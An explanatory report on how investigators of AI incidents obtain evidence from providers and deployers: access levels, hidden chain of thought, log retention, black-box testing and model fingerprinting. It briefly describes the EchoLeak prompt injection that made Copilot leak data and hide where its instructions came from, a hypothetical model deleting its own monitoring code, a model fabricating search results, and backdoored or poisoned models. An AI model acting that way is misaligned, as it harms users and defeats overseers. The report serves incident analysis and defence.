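# Provider cooperation and evidence disclosure in AI incident investigations

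## What an investigation needs to know and who holds the evidence

An AI incident investigation examines what an AI system did, and why, after the system has caused harm. Its findings may be challenged in court, before a regulator or in a contract dispute, so the investigator needs unaltered records of known origin. A bank or hospital that uses an AI assistant usually rents the underlying model over the internet from a company such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. That company holds much of the evidence, including the model itself, its training history and often the only full copy of its reasoning, and there is no standard procedure for requesting it.

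A model's provider is the company that develops it. The provider holds the model's weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model behaves. A deployer is an organisation that uses a provider's model in its own product or work. An investigator is anyone who tries to establish the cause of an incident, such as the provider's engineers, the deployer's security staff, a regulator, a litigant's expert or an outside research group. One organisation can have several of these roles. OpenAI is both provider and deployer of the model behind ChatGPT, and it is also an investigator when it looks into a user's complaint.

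*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) uses the definition of "incident" from the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries. That definition covers any event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, a violation of rights, or harm to property, communities or the environment. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares the definitions in several laws, which differ from the OECD's. The European Union's AI Act covers "serious incidents", a category close to the OECD's list but with higher thresholds. California's law on frontier models, SB 53, covers four narrow types of "critical safety incident". One type, which requires no injury, is a model deceiving its own developer to get round the developer's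 controls, outside a test and in a way that raises the risk of catastrophe. New York's RAISE Act adopts California's definition.

The provider is not always the first to notice a failure. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of failures in generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents.

### Three levels of access

How much an investigator can find out depends first on what material they can access. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) builds an investigation method on this premise. It distinguishes three levels of access, defined by the material the investigator has rather than by their job, and uses one invented incident as an example throughout.

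A regulated financial advisory firm runs an AI assistant from an outside supplier. The assistant has a system prompt (standing instructions that precede the user's messages), a searchable document store, each client's history, and a tool that executes transactions subject to policy checks. Over several weeks it begins to steer clients towards a fraudulent product, and eventually triggers a transaction that nobody authorised. Several explanations are possible. Someone may have poisoned the fine-tuning data (the examples used to train the model further for its job), corrupted an entry in the document store, or hidden instructions in text that the assistant later read (prompt injection). A model update may have changed the assistant's behaviour, or the controls on the transaction tool may have been flawed.

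The provider investigates with white-box access to the weights, the training data and the training configuration. It can compare the weights with a known good copy, look for backdoors and trace the steering to particular training examples. In the story, it traces the steering and concludes with high confidence that poisoned fine-tuning data caused it.

The firm has grey-box access, meaning it holds the deployment's logs, prompts, retrieved documents and tool records but cannot see the model's internals. It replays what it can and establishes that the suspicious document alone does not reproduce the steering and that the recorded policy checks ran as configured. These results make two explanations less likely and the model itself a more likely cause, though the firm cannot confirm it. Dehghantanha and Homayoun call this a finding of medium confidence.

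A regulator begins an investigation with black-box access, so it sees only the model's inputs, outputs, timing and other outward behaviour, plus whatever the firm passes on. It can keep transcripts and a version label, and it can use a surrogate model, which imitates the original, to show that the harmful pattern is systematic. But it cannot tell whether the fault lies in the model or in what the model read. It then learns that the provider has already updated the model, and it reaches its conclusion with low confidence.

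Dehghantanha and Homayoun invented both the incident and its outcome, so the example illustrates their argument without testing it. They say that nobody has yet evaluated their workflow on a body of real investigations. The levels are also simplifications, since an investigator may have weights but no training data, or logs but no system prompt. Still, a real case would share one difficulty with the example. The most confident answer comes from the provider whose own training data was at fault, so the firm and the regulator depend on that provider to report against itself. The firm can include the provider's finding in its incident report only if the provider cooperates. The finding would also need checking, because white-box access makes a definite answer possible but does not guarantee one. Dehghantanha and Homayoun acknowledge that tracing behaviour to training data is often approximate,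 sensitive to assumptions and hard for anyone else to reproduce.

### Which evidence answers which question

Ezell and colleagues start by listing the possible causes of an incident involving AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks using tools such as browsers or payment accounts. They then ask what information would confirm or exclude each cause. They model this approach on aviation accident investigation, which treats a crash as the result of a chain of causes, from management practices to a pilot's error.

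For an agent, the chain has three kinds of link. System factors are features of the agent that stay the same between uses: its training data and feedback, the learning methods, the system prompt, and the scaffolding, which is the code that connects the model to its user and tools. Contextual factors are specific to one occasion, such as a vague task, a broken tool or a web page with malicious text. Cognitive errors are the visible failures closest to the harm, in which the agent overlooks or misreads something, chooses badly or carries out an action incorrectly. (Ezell and colleagues use the term as an analytic label and do not suppose that agents think as people do.) In the financial firm's case, poisoned fine-tuning data would be a system factor and a corrupted document would be a contextual one. Either could lead the assistant to make the same cognitive error, mistaking a fraudulent product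 for a sound one, so investigators can tell little about the cause from the error alone.

EchoLeak, a vulnerability in the office assistant Microsoft 365 Copilot, is a real example of the same problem. Hidden instructions in an email could make Copilot disclose confidential data without the user doing anything. Researchers reported the flaw and Microsoft fixed it. Ezell and colleagues can name candidate causes of all three kinds from the public advisories, but they cannot tell whether Copilot misidentified the hidden commands as its user's or identified them as foreign and followed them anyway. To find out, they would need the activity log, the model's reasoning, and the documentation of Copilot's defences before and after the fix.

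The following inventory combines their account of what each item can reveal with Dehghantanha and Homayoun's account of who can usually reach it.

| Evidence | Question it helps to answer | Kind of cause it can reveal | Usual holder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activity log: user messages and outside text | What had the system read before it acted? | Contextual | Deployer, if it logs; provider, while it keeps its serving logs |
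| Activity log: answers and actions | What did the system do, and in what order? | All three | Deployer and provider, as above |
| Chain of thought | How did the model interpret the task, and why did it choose this step? | All three | Provider; the deployer often gets a summary or nothing |
| System prompt | Did standing instructions encourage the harm? | System | Whoever wrote it, deployer or provider |
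| Retrieved documents | Had someone planted or altered a source? | Contextual | Deployer |
| Tool records | What could the tools do, what did they return, and did they fail? | Contextual | Deployer; sometimes the user or the tool's operator |
| Version and settings | Is the system under test the one that did the harm? | All three, mainly by allowing a re-run | Provider; the deployer sees a version name and its own settings |
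| Weights | Does the fault lie inside the model? | All three, through tests on the model | Provider |
| Training data and change records | Where did the fault come from? | System | Provider |

In principle, deployers hold much of this evidence. Gruber and Hilgert (2026), in *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems*, examined what one deployer's machine contains. They installed OpenClaw, a popular open-source assistant that runs on the user's own computer and calls on a language model for its reasoning, on a virtual machine. They had it perform a series of actions, copied the disk after each one and compared successive copies to see which files had changed. The session files contained the user's messages, changes of model, and tool calls with their results and time stamps. But OpenClaw does not store the context window, which is the complete text given to the model at a given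 step, or the full descriptions of the available tools. An investigator with grey-box access can therefore reconstruct an agent's actions quite closely and still not know exactly what text the model was given before each one.

The chain of thought is the text in which a model reasons before it answers or acts, and it is the nearest thing to evidence of motive. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, an article on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, describes a hypothetical model that deletes the code monitoring it. The deletion looks the same whether the model was only trying to make a program faster or meant to escape oversight, but the two motives call for different responses. In the first case, a filter that holds destructive commands until a user approves them should be enough. In the second, the model will find a way round the filter, and the company needs stronger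 and more expensive measures. The article collects ten episodes in which alarming behaviour turned out to have a more innocent explanation. In one, the model Claude Opus 4.5 fabricated search results after testers had planted fake defamatory material about Anthropic, its developer. This looked like deceit, but the model had mistaken the planted material for a prompt injection, which its training had taught it to ignore. Investigators read the reasoning to form such hypotheses, then test them by changing parts of the input and running the model again.

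Deployers can rarely read a model's raw chain of thought. According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, a documentation page that covers models up to Claude Fable 5.2, no setting returns it. Customers receive either a summary written by a different model or an empty field, which is now the default. OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, written for GPT-5.5, describes a similar policy, in which the raw text stays hidden but customers may request a summary. The exception is a model that the deployer runs itself. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* explains how to pass on the full reasoning of the company's downloadable models, which its hosted models do not offer. Gruber and Hilgert observe that, with hosted models, someone examining an agent's files sees only the part of the reasoning that the provider chose to emit.

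Anthropic attaches an encrypted copy of the full reasoning to each reasoning block. The customer sends it back with the next message, and Anthropic's server decrypts it so that the model can continue from its earlier reasoning. OpenAI has a similar mechanism for customers whose data it does not store. A deployer that saves these blocks therefore holds the missing evidence, but only the provider can decrypt it. If the provider still had the key, it could in principle disclose the reasoning behind an incident even if it had kept no log. Investigators would still need to treat the text with caution. Gruber and Hilgert cite research, some of it by the providers, in which models often failed to mention the cues that had shaped their answers.

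The system prompt is easier to obtain when the deployer wrote it. When the provider runs the product itself, an outsider may have to rely on the provider's account. Ezell and colleagues note that in May 2025 xAI's chatbot Grok began to bring up an alleged white genocide in South Africa in unrelated conversations, and that xAI attributed this to a change in the system prompt.

Investigators can learn little from re-running a model unless they know the version and settings that produced the original output. The settings include temperature, which controls how random each answer is. The version name in a deployer's log is only the provider's label. Dehghantanha and Homayoun list model version attestation, which is verifiable, time-stamped proof of which version produced an output, among the things the field lacks.

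Weights and training records, last in the table, bear on the hardest questions. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, wants outside investigators to ask whether an agent's misbehaviour stems from particular training runs that rewarded it. This would require deep access to models and training data, and may still yield only a hypothesis. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made its model GPT-4o excessively flattering. According to Ezell and colleagues, the company had all its own records but could say only that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial, may together have caused the problem.

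### What disappears first

Investigators of ordinary computers collect the most fleeting evidence first, memory before disk, in an order of volatility that an internet guideline, RFC 3227, describes. Dehghantanha and Homayoun propose an equivalent for AI systems. From the shortest-lived to the most durable, it runs:

1. Accelerator memory, the model's working state on the specialised chip that runs it, which the next request may overwrite.
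2. The assembled context window, which usually vanishes with the request unless the serving software logs it.
3. Network traffic and tool calls in transit, which only a capture already under way can catch.
4. The main memory of the host computer, including the state of the agent software.
5. Serving and inference logs, if anyone switched logging on.
6. The document store, which changes whenever people add, remove or re-index material.
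7. Saved traces of the agent's actions, and the memory it has built up.
8. Weights and checkpoints, the saved copies of the model.
9. Training data and the record of how the model came about.

The practical rule is to collect the most volatile evidence within reach first, even if more durable evidence would prove more. The first three items are lost unless someone was recording them before the incident. Which logs are available also depends on configuration. Gruber and Hilgert found that OpenClaw deletes its runtime logs after 24 hours, although its session files last longer. Someone who runs a downloadable model on their own computer, using a program such as Ollama or LM Studio, may have all the model's weights but no reliable record of what it did. *Forensic Implications of Localized AI* (2026) urges the vendors of these programs to add an optional log with full prompts, answers and reliable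 time stamps.

Weights and training data survive for months or years, but the provider holds them. Dehghantanha and Homayoun call the resulting pattern an inversion, because the party first affected by an incident is often least able to reach the evidence that can best explain it. They argue for this pattern but have not measured it, and it holds best for faults that arise in training. If a corrupted document had caused the financial firm's trouble, the decisive evidence would have been in the firm's own store. But the firm could not have known that in advance, and it would still have needed the provider to rule out a fault in the model.

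The nine steps don't list the chain of thought separately. The model generates it anew for each request, so it is lost unless someone saves it, and with hosted models only the provider can read the full text.

### Six tests for a disclosure procedure

An investigator with black-box access must go to the provider for anything further, and Dehghantanha and Homayoun write that no standardised mechanism for such disclosure exists yet. A year earlier, Ezell and colleagues found that no secure, standardised system existed for reporting incidents that involve sensitive data. Sidhu and colleagues surveyed official and independent frameworks and count the lack of standard monitoring and reporting requirements as a significant gap. None of the three groups examined what courts can compel or what providers have agreed to by contract, so investigators may still have ways to get some of the evidence.

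To compare those routes one needs an idea of what a complete one would contain. The six tests below are this report's own.

1. Who may ask. In the financial example the regulator and the firm both need the provider's evidence, and so might a defrauded client. A route open only to the regulator would leave the other two dependent on it.

2. What triggers the duty. The fraud at the advisory firm is an incident by the OECD's definition. It might be a serious incident under the EU's AI Act if the losses were large enough, and it fits none of California's four types. A procedure has to name its threshold and say whether a near miss crosses it.

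3. What the provider must hand over. A duty to "cooperate" or to describe the cause can end in a letter. The test is whether the procedure names items from the inventory, and whether it reaches the raw chain of thought and the means to run the same version of the model again.

4. By when. Two deadlines matter, one for preserving the evidence and one for delivering it. The first has to be very short, because logs expire and models change while lawyers correspond.

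5. How the parties authenticate the evidence and keep it confidential. A provider's export is worth more with a cryptographic hash, a digital fingerprint that exposes any later change, and with a chain of custody, the documented history of who held it. The same files may contain customers' private conversations and the provider's trade secrets, so the procedure must also settle who may read them and how much an investigator may publish.

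6. What follows a refusal. The answer could be a fine, a court order, or a rule that lets the investigator draw conclusions from the provider's silence. In Dehghantanha and Homayoun's workflow, an investigator who cannot obtain disclosure has one step left, which is to note the gap in the report.

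## What can be concluded without the provider's evidence

An investigator who gets nothing from the provider can still question the system, save its answers and compare them with those of other systems. These methods can sometimes identify the model behind an anonymous chatbot. They can also show that a failure is real and roughly how often it happens, but they are much weaker at establishing its cause.

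### Questioning the system from outside

Repeated probing is the simplest method. The investigator takes a request from the incident transcript, sends it many times and counts how often the harmful answer recurs. One attempt proves little because a model's output is usually partly random, so the same request can produce different answers. The investigator then changes one detail at a time, such as the client's age or the product's name, and checks whether the count changes. With the financial firm's assistant, such tests might show that it promotes the fraudulent product to clients who mention retirement but rarely to others.

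Rare failures take many tests to find. If an assistant gives a harmful answer in one conversation out of 1,000, an investigator who runs 1,000 test conversations still has a 37% chance of seeing no harmful answer, and needs about 3,000 for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. These figures assume the investigator is asking the right sort of question. Testing may never reveal a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) points out that nobody can search all the possible inputs to a model. Testers have to guess which ones matter, and they tend to miss failures outside the usual test sets.

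An investigator who suspects that a service has changed since the incident can test this statistically by comparing its current answers to a fixed set of prompts with older answers to the same prompts. The test checks whether the two sets differ more than two samples from one unchanged system would by chance. One such test, Model Equality Testing, uses ten answers to each of 25 prompts, according to *Black-Box Forensics for Conversational LLM Agents* (White, Jafari and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026). A large difference shows that something changed, but it could be the model, the system prompt, a filter or the settings. The test also needs answers from before the change, which an investigator who arrives after the incident will have only if someone saved them.

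An investigator who cannot inspect the target system can study a surrogate model instead. They gather many questions and answers from the target, train an open model to give similar answers, and check that the two still agree on new questions. Since the investigator holds the surrogate's weights, they can examine its internals and form hypotheses about the original. There is some evidence that findings carry over. Casper and colleagues note that researchers developed several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 on open models, then tried them on the closed ones.

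An attack is easy to check because it either works on the target or fails, but an explanation of an incident has no such test. If a model recommends a fraudulent product, a surrogate trained on its answers will learn to recommend it too, whether the original model was poisoned or was sound but kept reading a corrupted document. The surrogate's behaviour therefore can't show which of these caused the incident. Dehghantanha and Homayoun list as an open problem the lack of a principled way to state how uncertain surrogate findings are. They also mention "reanimation", in which an investigator rebuilds a failed model's state from recovered files, but this is possible only if some of those files are available outside the provider.

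### Identifying an anonymous model

Sometimes an investigator doesn't know whose model a fraudster's chatbot runs on, and so doesn't know which provider to ask for evidence. White and colleagues tested whether the model can be identified through ordinary conversation, without access to its weights and without tricking the chatbot into revealing its instructions.

One study combined six base models (GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1-nano, Llama 3.1 8B, a small Qwen model and the two sizes of OpenAI's downloadable gpt-oss) with 20 system prompts that set a conversational style, such as concise, empathetic or Socratic. A second model, the "detective", then held short conversations with each combination on 70 topics, such as persuading a friend to sign up for a charity run. Classifiers trained on the transcripts named the right base model 98% of the time, and 95% of the time for the two gpt-oss models, which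 are the hardest to tell apart.

That figure may not carry over to real investigations, because the classifier had only six candidates to choose from and had seen examples of all of them. A real suspect may be running another model or a customised version of a familiar one. White and colleagues could not score the method on chatbots in actual use because the operators do not disclose their models, so there was nothing to check the answers against.

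Identifying the system prompt was harder. With two candidate prompts, a classifier picked the right one between 78% and 97% of the time, depending on the base model. Accuracy fell below 80% when the alternative was a paraphrase of the original prompt. With all 20 candidates, accuracy was 63% at best and about 21% for three of the models, compared with 5% for guessing. A fraudster can also write a new prompt in minutes, and a classifier that must be trained on each prompt in advance can't identify the newest ones.

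White and colleagues therefore turned to fingerprinting, which tests only whether two conversations came from chatbots with the same system prompt. An investigator could use it to connect separate scams to one operator or to detect an unannounced change to a service. They trained a language model to read two conversations together and score how likely they are to share a system prompt, using 15 prompts for training and the other five for testing. Both chatbots in every pair ran on the same base model, so the scores could not reflect differences between base models.

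The results below use AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen matching pair scores higher than a randomly chosen non-matching pair. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1.0 is perfect.

| Test by White and colleagues | AUC |
|---|---|
| Laboratory, one conversation from each chatbot | 0.77 |
| Laboratory, five conversations from each | 0.83 |
| Laboratory, 50 conversations from each | 0.94 |
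| Laboratory, base models absent from training | 0.75 |
| Five airlines' assistants, identifying details removed | 0.87, or 0.93 with 50 comparisons combined |
| Scammers' accounts, repeated messages removed | 0.81 |

The scam conversations came from real accounts on Bluesky, Truth Social and WhatsApp. The method first scored 0.96 on them, mostly because the scammers reused whole messages. White and colleagues removed the repeats to make the test stricter and report the lower score.

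Most of the useful signal is in the opening turns. In a smaller experiment with three-turn conversations, losing one turn lowered the AUC by 0.06 and losing two lowered it by about 0.20. In longer conversations, the AUC was 0.77 for excerpts from after the sixth turn and 0.87 for earlier ones. An investigator who has only the end of a victim's chat is therefore at a disadvantage. Having another model reword every message lowered the AUC by 0.10, but ten pairs of conversations brought it back to 0.94. Changes of topic, punctuation and temperature made little difference.

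For an accusation, the rate of false matches matters more than the AUC. With one conversation from each chatbot, a threshold that holds false matches to 1% finds only 23% of the true ones. With 50 conversations, it finds 90%. A second set of thresholds in the same paper performs worse, finding 76% of true matches at a false-match rate of 7%, so the method's error rate is still uncertain. Even at 1%, an investigator who compares one scam chatbot with 1,000 unrelated ones should expect about ten false matches. A match gives an investigator good reason to ask a provider which account was behind a conversation, but it is a poor substitute for the provider's answer.

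### Why different causes look alike

An investigator who knows the model and has reproduced the failure still doesn't know its cause. Besides the explanations considered in the financial firm's case, Dehghantanha and Homayoun list backdoors, jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's restrictions), gradual drift and the substitution of one model for another. They also include the possibility that nobody attacked anything and a model working as intended produced a harmful answer. An outside investigator may see the same bad advice in every case.

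Probing may add little, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the financial firm's assistant has only two possible faults, poisoned fine-tuning data or a corrupted document in its store, and the investigator initially considers them equally likely. Probing then shows that the assistant favours the fraudulent product in a certain pattern. The investigator puts the probability of this pattern at 0.30 if the fine-tuning data were poisoned and 0.25 if the document were corrupted. The probability that the data were poisoned therefore rises only from 0.50 to about 0.55.

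Bayes' rule multiplies the prior odds of poisoning by the probability of the evidence if poisoning was the cause, divided by its probability if it was not. Here the ratio is 0.30 / 0.25 = 1.2, so even odds become 1.2 to 1, a probability of 1.2 / 2.2, or about 55%. Later the provider discloses a training record showing that someone slipped in a batch of examples praising the product. The probability of such a record is 0.80 if poisoning was the cause and 0.02 if it was not, a ratio of 40.

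| Invented evidence | Probability if fine-tuning was poisoned | Probability if a document was corrupted | Ratio | Odds afterwards | Chance of poisoned fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | – | – | – | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| Probing results | 0.30 | 0.25 | 1.2 | 1.2 to 1 | about 55% |
| Provider's training record | 0.80 | 0.02 | 40 | 48 to 1 | about 98% |

More probing of the same kind would not reach the same odds. That would take 22 independent results, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.2, and asking the same question again does not produce an independent result. Repetition gives the investigator a more precise estimate of how often the assistant misbehaves, but both explanations predict that rate about equally well.

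If the provider's record had instead shown that a full and honest search found no suspicious examples, the ratio would have been 0.20 / 0.98, and the chance of poisoned fine-tuning would have dropped from 55% to about 20%. Either result would have been much stronger evidence than the probing. The calculation depends on its assumptions, above all that there are only two possible causes and that the record is genuine and complete. If the provider chose which records to show, both probabilities in the last row would change.

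Some outside tests do better than 1.2. If the investigator could run the assistant with its document store disconnected, and the steering continued, the corrupted document would become a very unlikely cause. But the investigator would need control over part of the system, and therefore the firm's cooperation, if not the provider's. Casper and colleagues note that, in general, testers with black-box access cannot study components separately and often cannot tell whether a safe answer came from the model or from a filter after it.

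Casper and colleagues' paper was part of a dispute about audits, the structured evaluations that several governments were including in their plans for AI regulation. In early 2024, as far as the public knew, outside auditors of the leading models mainly prompted them and read the outputs, and many calls for audits did not specify what access the auditor should have. Google had told the European Union in 2021 that testing inputs and outputs would always be better than direct access to source code, a claim that Casper and colleagues called unsubstantiated. They gave the example of checking whether a model tailors its answers to its users' politics. An auditor who can only prompt the model can collect reassuring examples. An auditor with access to the model's internal activity can check whether it represents the user's politics at all, and if it does not, that is much stronger evidence that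 the model isn't tailoring its answers. Casper and colleagues also asked for "outside-the-box" access, meaning documents, data and the developer's own test results, which help to trace a fault to its source.

Ezell, a joint first author of that paper, extended the argument from audits to incidents a year later. Ezell and colleagues recommended that developers set up secure programmes, on their premises or through special interfaces, so that investigators of severe incidents could work with the model version involved. Their precedent was the joint testing of OpenAI's o1 by British and American government institutes before its release. Unlike an auditor, who looks for failures in the current system, an incident investigator starts from a known failure but needs the system as it was on the day of the harm.

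### What the public learned about EchoLeak

EchoLeak, a flaw that let hidden instructions in an email extract confidential data from Microsoft 365 Copilot, shows what outsiders can find in a real product. The security company Aim Security discovered it in January 2025 and reported it to Microsoft. Aim's co-founder Adir Gruss says in *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked* (Goldman, 2025) that the team had spent about three months working out how Copilot operates. According to Gruss, Microsoft attempted a fix in April and found further problems in May, and Aim waited until the repair was complete before publishing in June.

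Outsiders established that the Copilot flaw existed, that it needed no action by the victim, and roughly what was exposed. Aim Security's *EchoLeak* lists the user's chat history and the files Copilot had fetched among the data at risk, and says most organisations using the default settings were very likely vulnerable.

The official notices contain much less. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), the notice from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, consists of one sentence about command injection, a severity score of 9.3 out of 10 and the product's name, with no version number. GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711*, an entry in a public catalogue of vulnerabilities, lists the flaw under a broader class of injection faults and marks Copilot as a service that runs only on its vendor's servers. This partly explains the brevity, since customers had nothing to install and didn't need to know which version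 to replace. For the same reason, they have no old copy of the software to examine.

Nobody outside Microsoft can confirm whether anyone used the flaw before the repair. Microsoft told Goldman that its customers were unaffected, and Aim repeats this on its page, citing Microsoft. The statement may well be true, but checking it would require records of what Copilot read and sent during the months when the flaw was open. What a customer could see would not be enough because, as Gruss explained, the attack also made Copilot hide where its instructions had come from.

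The cause is uncertain too. Ezell and colleagues infer from the public notices that Copilot's surrounding software failed to filter the malicious message on the way in and the confidential data on the way out. They could not say why, because the design of those defences is not public. They also could not say which other messages might have had the same effect, so outsiders cannot judge whether the repair fixed the underlying weakness or only blocked the version of the attack that Aim reported. In May 2026 Microsoft published *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), a notice about a different flaw with the same title as its EchoLeak notice, and readers cannot tell from the title whether the two flaws are related.

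### What incident databases cannot classify

Public collections of AI incidents often lack the provider's evidence too. The two best known, the AI Incident Database and the OECD's AI Incidents Monitor, draw on news articles, and the AI Incident Database also takes submissions from the public. An article usually gives the date, the industry, the people affected and the kind of harm, so researchers can use the collections to study which harms recur and where. Articles seldom include a prompt, a log or the model version.

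Ezell and colleagues borrow an example from editors of the AI Incident Database, in which two accidents involved the same self-driving vehicle and caused similar injuries. One happened because the vehicle braked unexpectedly, the other because it misidentified a stop sign. A classifier with only a basic outline of each accident would file both as collisions caused by "distribution shift", meaning conditions unlike those in the training data. An engineer would need to know what triggered each accident, because a fix for one may not prevent the other.

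The AI Incident Database attributes a chatbot's offensive remarks about minorities to "distributional bias". That label may be right, but it does not explain how the bias arose. Ezell and colleagues point out that with more information, investigators could ask, for instance, whether the people who rated the model's answers during training had received bad instructions.

The database's compilers know about this limit. Sidhu and colleagues report that one of its classification schemes, which records a system's goals, methods and failures, marks each label as either "known" or "potential". They also report that nobody has applied any of the schemes to every entry, so anyone who counts causes across the whole collection is counting an incomplete set of labels, some of them tentative. They mention a researcher who used language models to suggest possible causes from incident reports and arranged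 these causes in a fault tree, a diagram that works backwards from a failure to the events that could have led to it. This may give an investigator a useful list of things to check, but it cannot supply the missing logs.

### Questions that outputs can settle

Some questions are about outcomes rather than causes. In *AI System Access For Researchers and Other Third Parties* (March 2024), the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration observes that the access an evaluator needs depends on the question, and that input and output data may be enough to show whether an application has produced unlawfully discriminatory outcomes.

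In another example with invented numbers, an investigator tests a system that recommends whether to approve loans. The investigator submits 1,000 applications under names common in one ethnic group and the same 1,000 under names common in another. The system recommends approving 70% of the first set and 60% of the second. A gap that large would occur by chance far less than once in 10,000 such trials, and the applications are otherwise identical, so the names must have made the difference. The investigator can show that applicants were treated differently without knowing whether the bias came from the training data or the system prompt.

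Although a failed test is good evidence against a system, passing one clears it only for cases like those in the test. Casper and colleagues warn that a system can pass simple statistical tests for discrimination and still reason in a biased way, and that a developer who knows the test can adjust the answers the test covers without fixing the fault. If the investigator had found no gap, the system might still have discriminated by postcode or in longer applications.

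Outside testing also faces practical obstacles. NTIA warns that researchers may face claims that they broke a service's terms of use or bypassed its controls, and that a study of real loan decisions may need applicants' personal data. The lender is more likely than the model's provider to hold that data, so the investigator may still need the lender's cooperation.

### Grading findings for a court

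Dehghantanha and Homayoun propose grading each claim separately within one report, since claims in the same investigation rest on different evidence. In the financial firm's report, the provider's finding would be graded high confidence and the firm's own finding medium. The behaviour seen from outside would be graded low because the model has since changed.

The last of these grades is too blunt. A time-stamped transcript from a reliable source can be strong evidence that the assistant recommended the fraudulent product on a certain day. Any claim about why it did so deserves low confidence, as does the claim that it did so systematically if the investigator tested only the later version. An investigator who grades these claims together will give too little weight to the transcript or too much to the explanation.

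If a case goes to court, an opponent can challenge black-box findings in several ways. The investigator usually tests the service after the event, when the provider may have updated it without notice, and cannot prove that the tested model is the one that caused the harm. If the harmful answer does not reappear, the provider can say that the original was a fluke. Dehghantanha and Homayoun note that the randomness of AI systems can give a party plausible deniability in this way. If the expert studied a surrogate, the opponent will say that it is a different system. If the expert relies on fingerprinting, the known error rates come from a handful of models and prompts, which may not resemble the chatbot in the case.

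Findings from inside the provider can also be challenged. A judge may struggle to follow how an expert traced one answer to a few training examples among millions. But the provider's expert can at least preserve the model and rerun it for a sceptic. Dehghantanha and Homayoun expect investigators with the least access to have the most difficulty getting their evidence admitted in court.

Dehghantanha and Homayoun advise investigators who lack the provider's evidence to request it early, before further updates make the tests harder to repeat, and meanwhile to keep every transcript with its time and reported model version. The report should then describe what the system did without trying to give a full account of the causes. It is hard to predict how a court would treat such a report. Dehghantanha and Homayoun found no agreed evidentiary standards for this kind of work and no shared vocabulary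 for expressing uncertainty, so "low confidence" in one expert's report may mean something quite different in another's.

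## How evidence changes or disappears before anyone asks for it

Even a willing provider can hand over only what still exists when the request arrives. By then, without anyone trying to hide anything, the provider may have deleted the logs on schedule and replaced the model, and the deployer may have edited the documents that the model read.

### Deletion on a schedule

Suppose the financial firm's assistant begins steering clients on 1 March and makes the unauthorised transaction on 10 April, and the firm notices on 14 April. If the provider keeps logs for 30 days, its logs on 14 April go back only to 15 March, so the first two weeks of steering are missing. If lawyers then spend three weeks wording a request while deletion continues, the logs on 5 May go back only to 5 April, five days before the transaction.

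Thirty days is a common retention period for business customers, but the rules vary by product. The OpenAI entries in the table below come from *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT* and OpenAI's API documentation. The Claude entries come from Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* and *How long do you store my organization's data?*. The Google entries come from the *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*, *Additional usage policies* and Google's abuse-monitoring rules for cloud customers.

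| Service | Ordinary retention | Main exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Until the user deletes the chat, then up to 30 days; temporary chats up to 30 days | Longer for security or legal obligations |
| OpenAI API | Up to 30 days for abuse-monitoring logs; some features store content until the customer deletes it | Longer if the law requires it, or to protect OpenAI's services or third parties from harm; no such logs of content under zero retention |
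| Claude, consumer accounts | Until the user deletes the chat, then up to 30 days; up to five years in de-identified form if the user allows training | Flagged chats up to two years, their safety scores up to seven; longer for legal duties or disputes |
| Claude API | Up to 30 days | Same periods for flagged content; longer for legal duties; zero retention by agreement |
| Gemini apps | 18 months unless the user changes the setting; 72 hours for temporary chats | Chats that human reviewers have seen, up to three years even if the user deletes them; longer for legal or security reasons |
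| Gemini API | 55 days | None stated |
| Google Cloud, most Google models | No routine abuse-monitoring log | Flagged prompts up to 90 days, but by default not for customers with a Master Agreement |
| Google Cloud, Claude Fable and Mythos and OpenAI's flagship models | Up to 30 days | Zero retention for projects that the model's provider approves |

A consumer's saved chat can outlast a company's API log by years. Someone harmed by advice from ChatGPT can probably still find the conversation, unless they deleted it in distress and started the 30-day deletion period. Google's notice lists "model thinking steps" among the data it collects from Gemini users, so Google may hold some of the model's reasoning as well as its visible answers.

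The exceptions for flagged content help with some incidents much more than others. The automated classifiers detect violations of the provider's usage policy, which are mostly things that users do wrong. If a user asks for malware, Anthropic may keep the conversation for two years. But when an assistant recommends a bad investment to a client who did nothing wrong, the classifiers may not flag the conversation, and Anthropic then deletes it after 30 days. After two years, Anthropic no longer has the flagged chats either, though it may still have their classifier scores.

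An investigator may also ask the wrong company. Businesses often reach a model through a cloud platform, and the platform may hold the log. Google's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform and zero data retention* explains that Google stores the logs when customers use OpenAI's flagship models on Google's cloud, and that a customer's zero-retention approval from OpenAI does not apply there. A customer with that approval may therefore wrongly believe that no record exists, and a letter sent only to OpenAI may not reach the company that holds the log.

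### Zero retention and the case for it

Under a zero-data-retention contract, the provider discards each prompt and answer once it has processed the request. OpenAI grants these terms to customers it approves. On Google Cloud, customers have to set up zero retention themselves by turning off caches and avoiding certain features. Some data can remain after the request. Google's default caches hold data for up to 24 hours, and its search feature stores queries for up to three days without linking them to a customer. OpenAI keeps images that its scanner flags as possible child sexual abuse material, whatever the contract. This data would be of little use to the financial firm.

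A court also cannot obtain data that a provider never stored. When a court ordered OpenAI to preserve deleted chats in its dispute with The New York Times, OpenAI told its zero-retention customers that the order did not affect them. The deployer chooses the retention terms, and the client who later loses money has no say in them. If the deployer kept its own logs, an investigator can still reconstruct most of what happened. But the model's raw reasoning is lost unless the deployer saved the encrypted reasoning blocks and the provider can still decrypt them.

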